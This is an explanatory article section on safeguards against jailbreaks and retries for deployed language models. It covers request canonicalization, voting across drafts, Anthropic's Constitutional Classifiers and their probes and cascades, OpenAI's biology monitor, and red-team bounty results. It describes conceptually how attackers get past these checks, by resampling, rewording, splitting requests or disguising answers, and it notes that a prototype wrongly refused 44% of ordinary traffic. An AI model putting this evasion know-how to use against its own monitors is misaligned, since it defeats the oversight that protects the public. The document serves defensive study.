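Canonicalization converts each request to a standard form, so small variations are less likely to prevent an exact match. The system can use the standard form to look up a stored verdict, compute a seed or run a classifier. Each canonicalization step removes irrelevant differences between requests but may also remove meaningful ones.

| Step | What it merges | What it can damage |
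| --- | --- | --- |
| Unicode normalization (compatibility form) | Full-width and ordinary letters, or two encodings of the same accented letter | Superscripts, so that 10² becomes 102 |
| Replacing look-alike characters | Latin and Cyrillic letters with the same shape | Genuine Russian text |
| Standardizing spaces and case | Extra spaces and capitals | Python code, in which indentation has meaning |
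| Decoding | Encoded text and its plain version | Data that only resembles encoded text |
| Translation or paraphrase | Different languages and wordings | Fine distinctions of meaning |

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character. Its normalization rules don't merge look-alike characters from different alphabets, so those need a separate step.

The first four steps can handle trivial rewording. In the watermark audit described earlier, spaces between digits alone made Claude Fable 5.1 refuse some requests. If the system removed the spaces, both versions would get the same treatment, though canonicalization can't show whether the refusal or the answer was right.

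Damage from converting a request to a standard form matters less if the system uses that form only for lookup and judging and sends the model the original, so that code, for example, keeps its indentation. But the check and the model then receive different texts, and a conversion error could hide something from the check that the model can still process. A provider can reduce this risk by checking both versions.

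Paraphrasing goes further because it replaces the user's words altogether. The best-known measurements come from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the main early comparison of defenses against attacks that append an optimized string of odd characters to a request. In its tests, another model paraphrased each request before the target model read it. For Guanaco-7B, a small open model, this cut the attack success rate from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% measured with no attack. Paraphrasing therefore removed almost all the benefit of the odd string but did not change the model's ordinary willingness to comply.

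The same researchers tested retokenization, which splits words into smaller and less usual tokens. They reasoned that an optimized string depends on an exact combination of tokens, while models can still read ordinary text split this way because their training data contains many misspellings. They said paraphrasing could change the model's behavior dramatically, and in that respect they preferred retokenization. *LightDefense* (2025) still used both methods as baselines for a newer defense.

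Those results are now mostly of historical interest. They don't transfer well to resampling because changing an optimized string's characters breaks it, while a good paraphrase of a forbidden request in plain English preserves the request's meaning.

Paraphrasing requests isn't a reliable way to canonicalize them either. Two requests with the same meaning will usually produce different paraphrases, so an exact cache will still miss. If the paraphrasing model samples at random, sending the same request twice also gives the target model two different wordings, so the attacker gets a rewording without writing one. Running the paraphraser deterministically, or storing its output, fixes only the second problem.

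### Requiring several drafts to agree

A provider can also generate several drafts and answer only if enough of them comply. Randomized-smoothing defenses do a version of this by making several copies of the request, changing each copy slightly at random, answering them all and following the majority.

Suppose the model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time and wrongly refuses a legitimate one 1% of the time. If the provider draws four independent drafts and requires all four to comply, the harmful request succeeds with probability 0.05^4, or 0.000625%. The legitimate request fails if any draft refuses, which has probability 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. Requiring only a majority of five drafts to comply would block fewer legitimate requests but let more harmful ones through.

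| Rule | Harmful request gets an answer | Legitimate request gets a refusal | Harmful requests sent for an even chance of success | Drafts per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One draft | 5% | 1% | 14 | 1 |
| All four must comply | 0.000625% | 3.9% | about 111,000 | 4 |
| Three of five must comply | 0.12% | 0.001% | about 600 | 5 |

The majority rule reduces both kinds of error because the model usually handles both requests correctly, and voting makes its usual response more likely. Requiring unanimity lets the harmful request through far less often but wrongly refuses the legitimate one more often.

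These gains depend on p being low for the particular wording. An average of 5% could also mean that one wording in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case four drafts would always agree and the average would stay at 5%. If a wording succeeds 90% of the time, requiring four drafts to agree still lets it through 66% of the time, and taking the majority of five raises its success rate to 99%. Drafts therefore protect well against someone who resends a request the model rarely answers, but much less against someone who searches for a wording it usually answers. Randomly changing each copy helps a little, since a wording that works only in its exact form will fail on most of the altered copies.

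Switching accounts makes no difference because the system keeps no record of earlier attempts. For the same reason, each retry is as likely to succeed as the last.

Extra samples made verdicts more stable in Larsen's data. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single sample agreed with the full set's verdict 90.3% of the time, and three samples agreed about 95% of the time. Larsen was studying how to evaluate models, but the finding also applies to defending them. Even with three samples, a fair number of borderline requests remain undecided.

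The method costs more than any other in this section. At the Opus 5.5 price of $20 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 2 cents, and four drafts cost 8. The provider can generate the drafts in parallel, but it can't show the user any text until it has judged them all. Judging only the opening of each draft would be cheaper, but some models open with a refusal phrase and then comply. The drafts also need randomness, because at temperature 0 they would be nearly identical and the provider would mistake a repeated error for agreement.

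Drafts from different models are less likely to share a mistake. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives an algorithm for combining k models when the operator trusts at least s of them to be safe, without knowing which. The system picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then calculates how probable each of the k models would have made that exact answer, and accepts it with probability

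(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities).

With three models and s = 2, if all three give an answer the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the system always accepts it. If one model gives it a probability of 1% and the other two give it 0.001%, the ratio is about 0.003, so the system rejects it 99.7% of the time. The system draws again after each rejection and declines to answer after R failed rounds. Lowering s or R makes the output safer but refusals more frequent.

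This reduces p but not to zero, and a user who gets a refusal can start another R rounds by asking again. It probably also works better for short answers than long ones, because two safe models can agree completely on what to write and still give very different probabilities to one particular page of text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a coin toss after the last round to reduce the resulting refusals. Half the time the system still declines, and otherwise it returns one of the highest-scoring candidates it had rejected.

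## How do classifiers make a refusal hold across samples?

A classifier lowers p on every attempt, because a harmful answer has to get past it too. How well the refusal holds against retries depends on whether the classifier classifies every attempt the same way. The user gains nothing by resending a request that it recognizes every time, but if it has a small chance of missing each new answer, the user can keep asking until it misses one.

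Anthropic has published detailed accounts of such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers, which its researchers built to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most target questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that making a weapon takes many steps, and that someone without training would need detailed and reliable help with nearly all of them.

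### From written rules to training data

The classifiers take their name from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. It allows explanations of school chemistry, household products, medicines and cooking, along with many subjects unrelated to chemistry. Without the list of allowed subjects, the classifiers would block many more harmless requests.

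Sharma and colleagues used language models to turn these rules into training examples. They started with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trains to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This model wrote requests for each category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model then removed any refusals.

The researchers also rewrote the examples in many ways, such as translating them, paraphrasing them and putting them into the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier learns from these to give the same verdict on many versions of one request. Canonicalization pursues the same goal with fixed rules, but a trained classifier can also recognize versions that no rule covers. The researchers had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and they added harmless questions and answers from contractors to reduce false positives.

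Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting each generally improved detection. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples, which is faster than collecting them by hand.

### Checking the request and stopping the answer

The 2025 system has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, both language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The input classifier checks everything the user sends and can block it before the model starts responding. Anthropic also trained it to block requests that try to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past a classifier that checks only answers.

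After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can start reading immediately, which they can't do when the system has to compare several finished drafts.

Training this classifier is harder because each example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier has to judge unfinished answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared its estimate at every token with the final label. If y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and p_t is the estimate after t tokens, training minimizes the sum over all t of

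−[y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)],

plus a term that preserves the classifier's ability to predict text.

For p_t, the researchers could use either the score of the latest token, s_t, or the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system works in practice, because one high score is enough to stop the answer for good. But then only the highest-scoring token affects the training, which can make it unstable. They solved this by moving gradually from one to the other:

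p_t = (1 − w) s_t + w × max(s_1, …, s_t),

where w rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Stopping an answer midway helps only if the user hasn't already read the harmful part. To check how often the stop comes too late, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful. The main tests judged complete answers, so they don't count these late stops as failures.

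### The January 2025 test

In an automated test, Anthropic used classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a larger model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

The researchers generated the attempts by combining ten questions about chemical weapons with known jailbreak techniques and changes to the text. They kept only those that worked on the helpful-only model. The post gives a total of 10,000 prompts. The paper gives the result for the 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. An attempt succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones, so a successful answer could still leave out most of the information.

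Anthropic also ran the system on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer product. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. An earlier prototype, tuned to miss as little as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Most of the improvement between the two versions was therefore in refusing fewer harmless requests, which the researchers credit to a longer list of allowed subjects, new thresholds and more varied training data.

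Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computation. They based this on Anthropic's prices for each model and the average length of 1,000 exchanges, which was 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The input classifier reads 97% of those tokens, so it accounts for nearly all of the extra cost.

The researchers also measured how much each of the prototype's two classifiers contributed. They took a random sample of prompts that human testers had sent to the prototype and ran them on different versions of the system. With only the model's own refusals, the attack success rate was about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. The 14% rate was low because many testers had altered the harmful questions so much that even the helpful-only model gave a harmful answer just 16% of the time.

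All of these success rates are shares of prompts, so, like published refusal rates, they don't show how much resampling would help.

### Reading the answer together with the request

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses of judging requests and answers separately. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text, so that the input classifier didn't recognize it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, so that the output classifier didn't detect the harm because it lacked the request that explained the disguise.

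Disguises make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A defense that forces attackers to use disguises therefore has some value even when they get past it, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

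The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, as before, and then checks the answer together with the request, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. They didn't need a new training method because the existing input classifier already worked well when they gave it the answer too. Human testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query as with the two classifiers. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old setup, which checked the output with a smaller model.

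### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

To use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and a larger one checks only those that the small one flags. The small classifier doesn't block anything itself, so it can flag far more harmless traffic than a classifier that makes the final decision.

In this version, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The small classifier therefore accounted for 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total cost. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, and human testers found serious vulnerabilities at about the same rate.

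In a cascade, the large classifier checks only what the small one flags, so the cascade can't catch any attack the small one misses. The researchers reduced this weakness by setting the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their own test data.

### Using the model's own calculations

The small classifier accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already calculated. Every layer of a language model produces a long list of these numbers, called activations, as the model processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange looks harmful.

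A probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' worked example for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake. If one harmless token in a million triggered it, it would flag about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk with logit smoothing. During training, they average the probe's logit, which is its raw score before conversion into a probability, over the latest 16 tokens. A single high score then has little effect, but a run of high scores still raises the average. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing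 only one number.

They also changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Take two exchanges that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. An ordinary loss would compare the opening with the label "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, and would push the probe toward a 50% estimate for text that is perfectly innocent. The new loss weights each token by

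w_t = exp(z_t/τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens in the exchange),

where z_t is the smoothed score at token t and τ is a setting that the researchers fixed at 1. If the harmless opening scores −4 and a later harmful passage scores 3, a token in the passage has e^7, or about 1,100, times the weight of one in the opening. The probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, the same weighting makes a confident false alarm very costly, which is appropriate because a single flag can end the answer.

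The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in its training data. The best version used activations from every layer and had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, nearly as low as that of a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

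### The final system and its cost

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, for example, the final score is −0.7, so strong evidence of harmlessness from the classifier can outweigh weak evidence of harm from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the combination caught more attacks than either part alone. They chose the weights for that comparison using the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

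The system ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. It would therefore have blocked fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

The researchers compare four systems, with the compute cost of their version of the 2025 design set at 100.

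| System | What checks the exchange | Relative compute cost | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads the request and the answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

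The proportions given earlier explain most of the final reduction in compute. If the cascade used 27.8 when it ran its small classifier on all traffic and its large one on a tenth of it, the large classifier alone would use about 64 on all traffic. Running it on 5.5% of traffic uses 3.5, and the probe adds almost none.

The 3.5% is a share of the older system's overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an increase of roughly 1% in the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.0. The two figures are compatible. If the older system added 23.7% to the model's compute, as in the 2025 test, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This is a rough check, because the older system in the 2026 comparison had a different output classifier and guarded a different model.

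Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38-point figure from 2025, which came from a small sample and a classifier for chemical weapons only. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The rates in the table aren't strictly comparable either, since the systems guarded different Claude models. According to an appendix to the paper, the refusal rates are first-week figures, but the main text gives a month for the final system.

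The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system would refuse, including any requests it should refuse. It therefore isn't a false-positive rate either, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

### When a miss repeats and when it doesn't

Suppose a model complies with a forbidden request in 5% of samples, and a classifier misses 2% of the resulting harmful answers. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds depends on how the misses are spread across those answers.

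If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer that the classifier misses, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Now suppose that the classifier always recognizes 98% of requests and never recognizes the other 2%. Retrying a recognized request never works. If a request is not recognized, only the model can refuse it, and the model will almost certainly comply at least once in 1,000 samples. The user's overall chance of success is 0.02 × (1 − 0.95^1000), or about 2%.

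| Attempts | A fresh chance of a miss each time | Each request always or never recognized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 2.0% |

A test with one attempt per request gives 0.1% in both cases, so it can't show which kind of classifier the provider has. Real classifiers presumably fall somewhere between the two, and even a small random error can make resampling effective. For example, if a classifier always misses 1% of requests and has a fresh 1% chance of missing each answer to the rest, at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds about 40% of the time.

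An input classifier gives nearly the same verdict each time it checks the same prompt. This works like a shared cache of refusals, except that the provider doesn't have to store anything and the block also applies to the first person who tries the prompt. But a dangerous wording that gets through once will keep getting through, leaving only the later checks and the model's own refusals to stop it.

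An output classifier judges a different text on every attempt. Some of its mistakes may repeat, for instance if it hasn't learned to recognize a particular substance, but others depend on how the model happens to phrase the answer. An exchange classifier's verdict on the request alone repeats across attempts, but its verdict on the answer may change.

Rewording a request can remove the advantage of a repeatable input verdict. If the verdicts on different wordings were independent, a user who reworded the request each time would again have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. The translations and paraphrases in the training data should help, because they teach the classifier to respond to a request's content rather than its wording. To the extent that this works, a classifier that recognizes a request in one wording will also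 block it in others.

Multiplying 5% by 2% also assumes that the model is no more likely to comply with the requests that the classifier misses, but a good disguise might get past the classifier and also make the model more likely to comply. If an input classifier missed 2% of requests and the model complied with all of those, the first attempt would succeed 2% of the time, twenty times the original estimate.

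Combining detectors works better when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 2% of attacks, the pair misses 0.04% if their errors are independent, but still 2% if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their detectors ranked jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier's less closely than a second separate classifier's did, which probably explains why adding the probe helped more than adding that classifier. This measurement compares detectors on the same exchange, so it doesn't show how often one system changes its verdict when a user sends the same request again. That rate would determine where Anthropic's classifiers fall between the two columns of the table.

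### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

For GPT-5, OpenAI also used a check that takes little compute followed by one that takes more, but the first check looks for a topic rather than for harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation relates to biology. If it does, the content goes to a monitor, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before reaching a verdict. The monitor compares the answer with a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it.

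The two checks run on all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. They cover the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools and its final answer. OpenAI expected people seeking biological weapons to rely mainly on "persistent probing", which includes repeated attempts such as resampling.

Recognizing a subject is easier than recognizing bad intent, and a topic filter like OpenAI's doesn't need retraining for every new jailbreak technique. But it sends a lot of ordinary biology to the monitor, which takes more compute to run. Anthropic's probe escalates only what looks harmful, whatever the subject, so it can avoid escalating most harmless biology. Both designs can fail at the first stage. For example, a request that doesn't look like biology will never reach OpenAI's monitor.

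OpenAI published results for each stage:

| Stage | Share of target cases caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic filter, looking for biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, looking for dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI tested the monitor on a deliberately difficult set, which included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk. The monitor would presumably do better on ordinary traffic. OpenAI ran these tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and didn't repeat them for GPT-5 because the monitoring models were the same. The company accepted more false positives to reduce misses.

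The monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous cases in this difficult group, and how much resampling helps a user depends heavily on whether those misses repeat. If each harmful answer had an independent 16% chance of getting past the monitor, at least one of ten would get through 83% of the time. If the monitor always missed the same 16% of cases, ten harmful answers would be no more likely to get one through than a single answer. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these possibilities.

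OpenAI may also hold back the whole answer until the monitor has approved it, but only for users of its developer interface whom its systems have already flagged. This avoids the late stops that Anthropic found when its classifier checks an answer while the user is reading it, though the user has to wait. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model generates the answer.

### Current models and the subjects they cover

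OpenAI still uses classifiers with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists them among the production safeguards that make harmful answers much harder to obtain. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the launch doesn't mention a topic filter or a reasoning monitor for biology, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the GPT-5 arrangement in its old form. The overview does describe a new measure that affects p directly, which is training Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

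OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers who adapt over several turns, and reports the results by number of attempts. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures resistance to retries much better than a refusal rate over single answers does, and Astra did better on it than earlier models. But OpenAI ran the test on the model alone, without the production classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the whole system resists these attacks.

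Anthropic tested its final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer among its newest models, so the published results can't show how often the classifiers around Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 miss an attack.

These classifiers cover a limited range of subjects. The 86% and 4.4% figures are for chemical weapons alone, while the 2026 classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI designed its GPT-5 safeguards for biological and chemical risk, but the topic filter detects only biology. According to Anthropic's billing rules, its newer products also block some requests about cybersecurity, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of Claude's reasoning, but the rules don't specify what kind of classifier blocks them.

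A classifier is trained to treat anything outside its subject as harmless. Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution lists ransomware, phishing scams and counterfeit money among the topics to let through, because that classifier's only job is to stop chemical weapons. If no other classifier covers such a request, the model's own refusal is the only check on the answer.

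## What have red-teaming challenges shown about these classifiers?

Red-teaming challenges have shown that a skilled person needs days of work to find one strategy that beats Anthropic's classifiers on most questions, but single harmful answers get through much more often. In red teaming, people attack a system with its developer's permission to find its weaknesses. Unlike testing with a fixed set of prompts, red teaming lets attackers learn from each block and change their approach.

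### The first bounty program

The first challenge ran for two months before Anthropic published its method in early 2025. Anthropic organized it with HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report security flaws. It invited 405 people and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a strategy, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

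An answer counted if it earned at least half the helpful-only model's average score on a checklist of technical details. None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful tester answered six across several reports.

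The "3,000 hours" that Anthropic quotes for this program is the low end of the researchers' estimate. Their main estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs and testers' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

Some of the answers that passed were less useful than their scores suggest. In the most serious reports, testers mostly reworded a question until it looked harmless, or got very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and found they lacked the context someone would need to act on them. But the testers had little reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail, because Anthropic paid them at that point.

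One report did seem to answer all ten questions. A software error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count this as a jailbreak because the classifier had worked, but a real attacker could also have used the error, so it was a failure of the deployed system.

The main caveat to this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers later built a version covering the same topics with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, and it blocked more of the testers' prompts than the prototype had. But the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to attack the new version.

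### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 seem to be only the people who passed the first level, which is how Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes them, so more people probably tried.

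Four participants, one of them a team, passed all eight levels, all in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another's strategy borderline, because that participant had to feed the model parts of one answer and adapt the strategy substantially for some other questions. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

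Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth, so a strategy that worked on most questions still needed adjusting for the next. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Someone trying to make a weapon would have no grader and would have to test an answer by following it, which is far slower and more difficult.

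Anthropic also compared the answers that passed with those of a helpful-only model. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers averaged 59% to 75% of the helpful-only model's score. On the second question, they scored slightly higher, with 4.8 points against 4.4. Anthropic suggests that jailbreaks make the model less capable, but it also says that much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores therefore don't show how good the answers could have become with more work.

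The demonstration used different classifiers from the ones that Anthropic put into its products that May. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be easier to beat because they were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives.

### How often testers found serious vulnerabilities

For the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues used bounty programs to compare the four systems from the previous section. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning strategies that elicited answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the helpful-only model's score. This is a lower bar than requiring answers to all eight.

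| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Time to find them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 33 hours on average |
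| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 30 hours |

The times are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of vulnerability, and the testers reported their own hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system, and the one vulnerability they found did not get it to answer all eight questions.

The very low rates in the table measure how often testers discovered vulnerabilities, not p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A strategy counts as one vulnerability no matter how many harmful answers it produces, but the query count includes everything sent by testers whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, such as harmless trial questions, early drafts and repeated uses of a strategy that already works. Suppose a tester sends 5,000 queries before finding a strategy, then uses it to get 1,000 harmful answers from 1,000 more queries. The discovery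 rate is one in 6,000, or 0.17 per thousand, but 17% of the queries produced a harmful answer.

The first program also shows that the two measures can differ widely. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the prototype, but in the sample of testers' prompts mentioned earlier, about five prompts per thousand got a harmful answer past both of its classifiers.

The numbers of vulnerabilities are also very small. If the production-grade system were as easy to beat as the last-generation one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would find one or none about 48% of the time, so the table gives almost no evidence that the production-grade system is harder to beat than the cascade. These calculations assume that each discovery is independent. If one skilled tester found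 several vulnerabilities, the evidence is weaker than the calculations suggest.

The rules changed between programs too. For the two-stage and production-grade systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for strategies that answered fewer questions. It also let testers use the model without spending credits. The rate also depends on how testers work. If they automate more of their attempts, the number of queries rises and the rate can fall even if the classifiers haven't improved. Testers of the production-grade system sent about 114 queries an hour.

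The table also leaves out universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade that experts found outside the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge these in a footnote, which says that finding them took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty testers had found no strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that compares four leading models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, ran the test. A measure like this is more useful to a provider concerned about resampling, because it can include the cost of failed attempts.

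### The dispute over universal jailbreaks

On the day Anthropic published the first program's results, Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, was disappointed that testers had to find a single universal jailbreak, because a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The program did find such gaps. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question with half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers, and four contained answers to the hardest.

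Anthropic defends the goal by arguing that an untrained person needs help with nearly every step of making a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only a few questions would leave that person stuck. It expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months and to be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a weapon requires N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. The 60% comes from the most successful tester, who got answers to six of ten questions. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step is then 0.6^N, which is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The researchers present this only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but some questions proved much easier than others. An attacker who can't get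 an answer to a hard question may also be able to find it elsewhere.

The public demonstration somewhat weakens Anthropic's defense. Two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions by using different strategies for different questions rather than a universal jailbreak. A real attacker could do the same, though without a grader to confirm which answers were good enough.

Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker when a small amount of help is enough. For example, it can't rule out that someone could quickly get a useful plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It considers this less likely than a long project with continual help, but admits it is uncertain.

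Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different attackers. Looking for a universal jailbreak makes sense if the attacker is a novice who needs help with everything. But a trained chemist who is missing one detail needs only one answer, and so does anyone who resends a single refused request. The partial failures that Willison wanted to count are therefore more informative about resampling.

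### Testing without account bans

A customer who sets off the classifiers hundreds of times may lose their account before finding a jailbreak. The testers apparently didn't face this risk. In the first program, Anthropic counted people as active only after the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. In the 2026 programs, Anthropic measured the queries of people who continued despite repeated blocks.

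Anthropic still runs a bounty program, now with questions about biological threats. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get free access to a special version of its latest model, with the same classifiers as the public version, and may use it only for authorized testing. The rules don't mention bans for triggering the classifiers, and such bans would make little sense in a program that pays people to attack the system. Participants also sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed, so outsiders depend largely on the company's account of the results.

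Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long public demonstration so that participants could look for weaknesses in that particular set. It says that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and could update the classifiers if it found a vulnerability.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, but set off many flags. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and it says that so many flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned.

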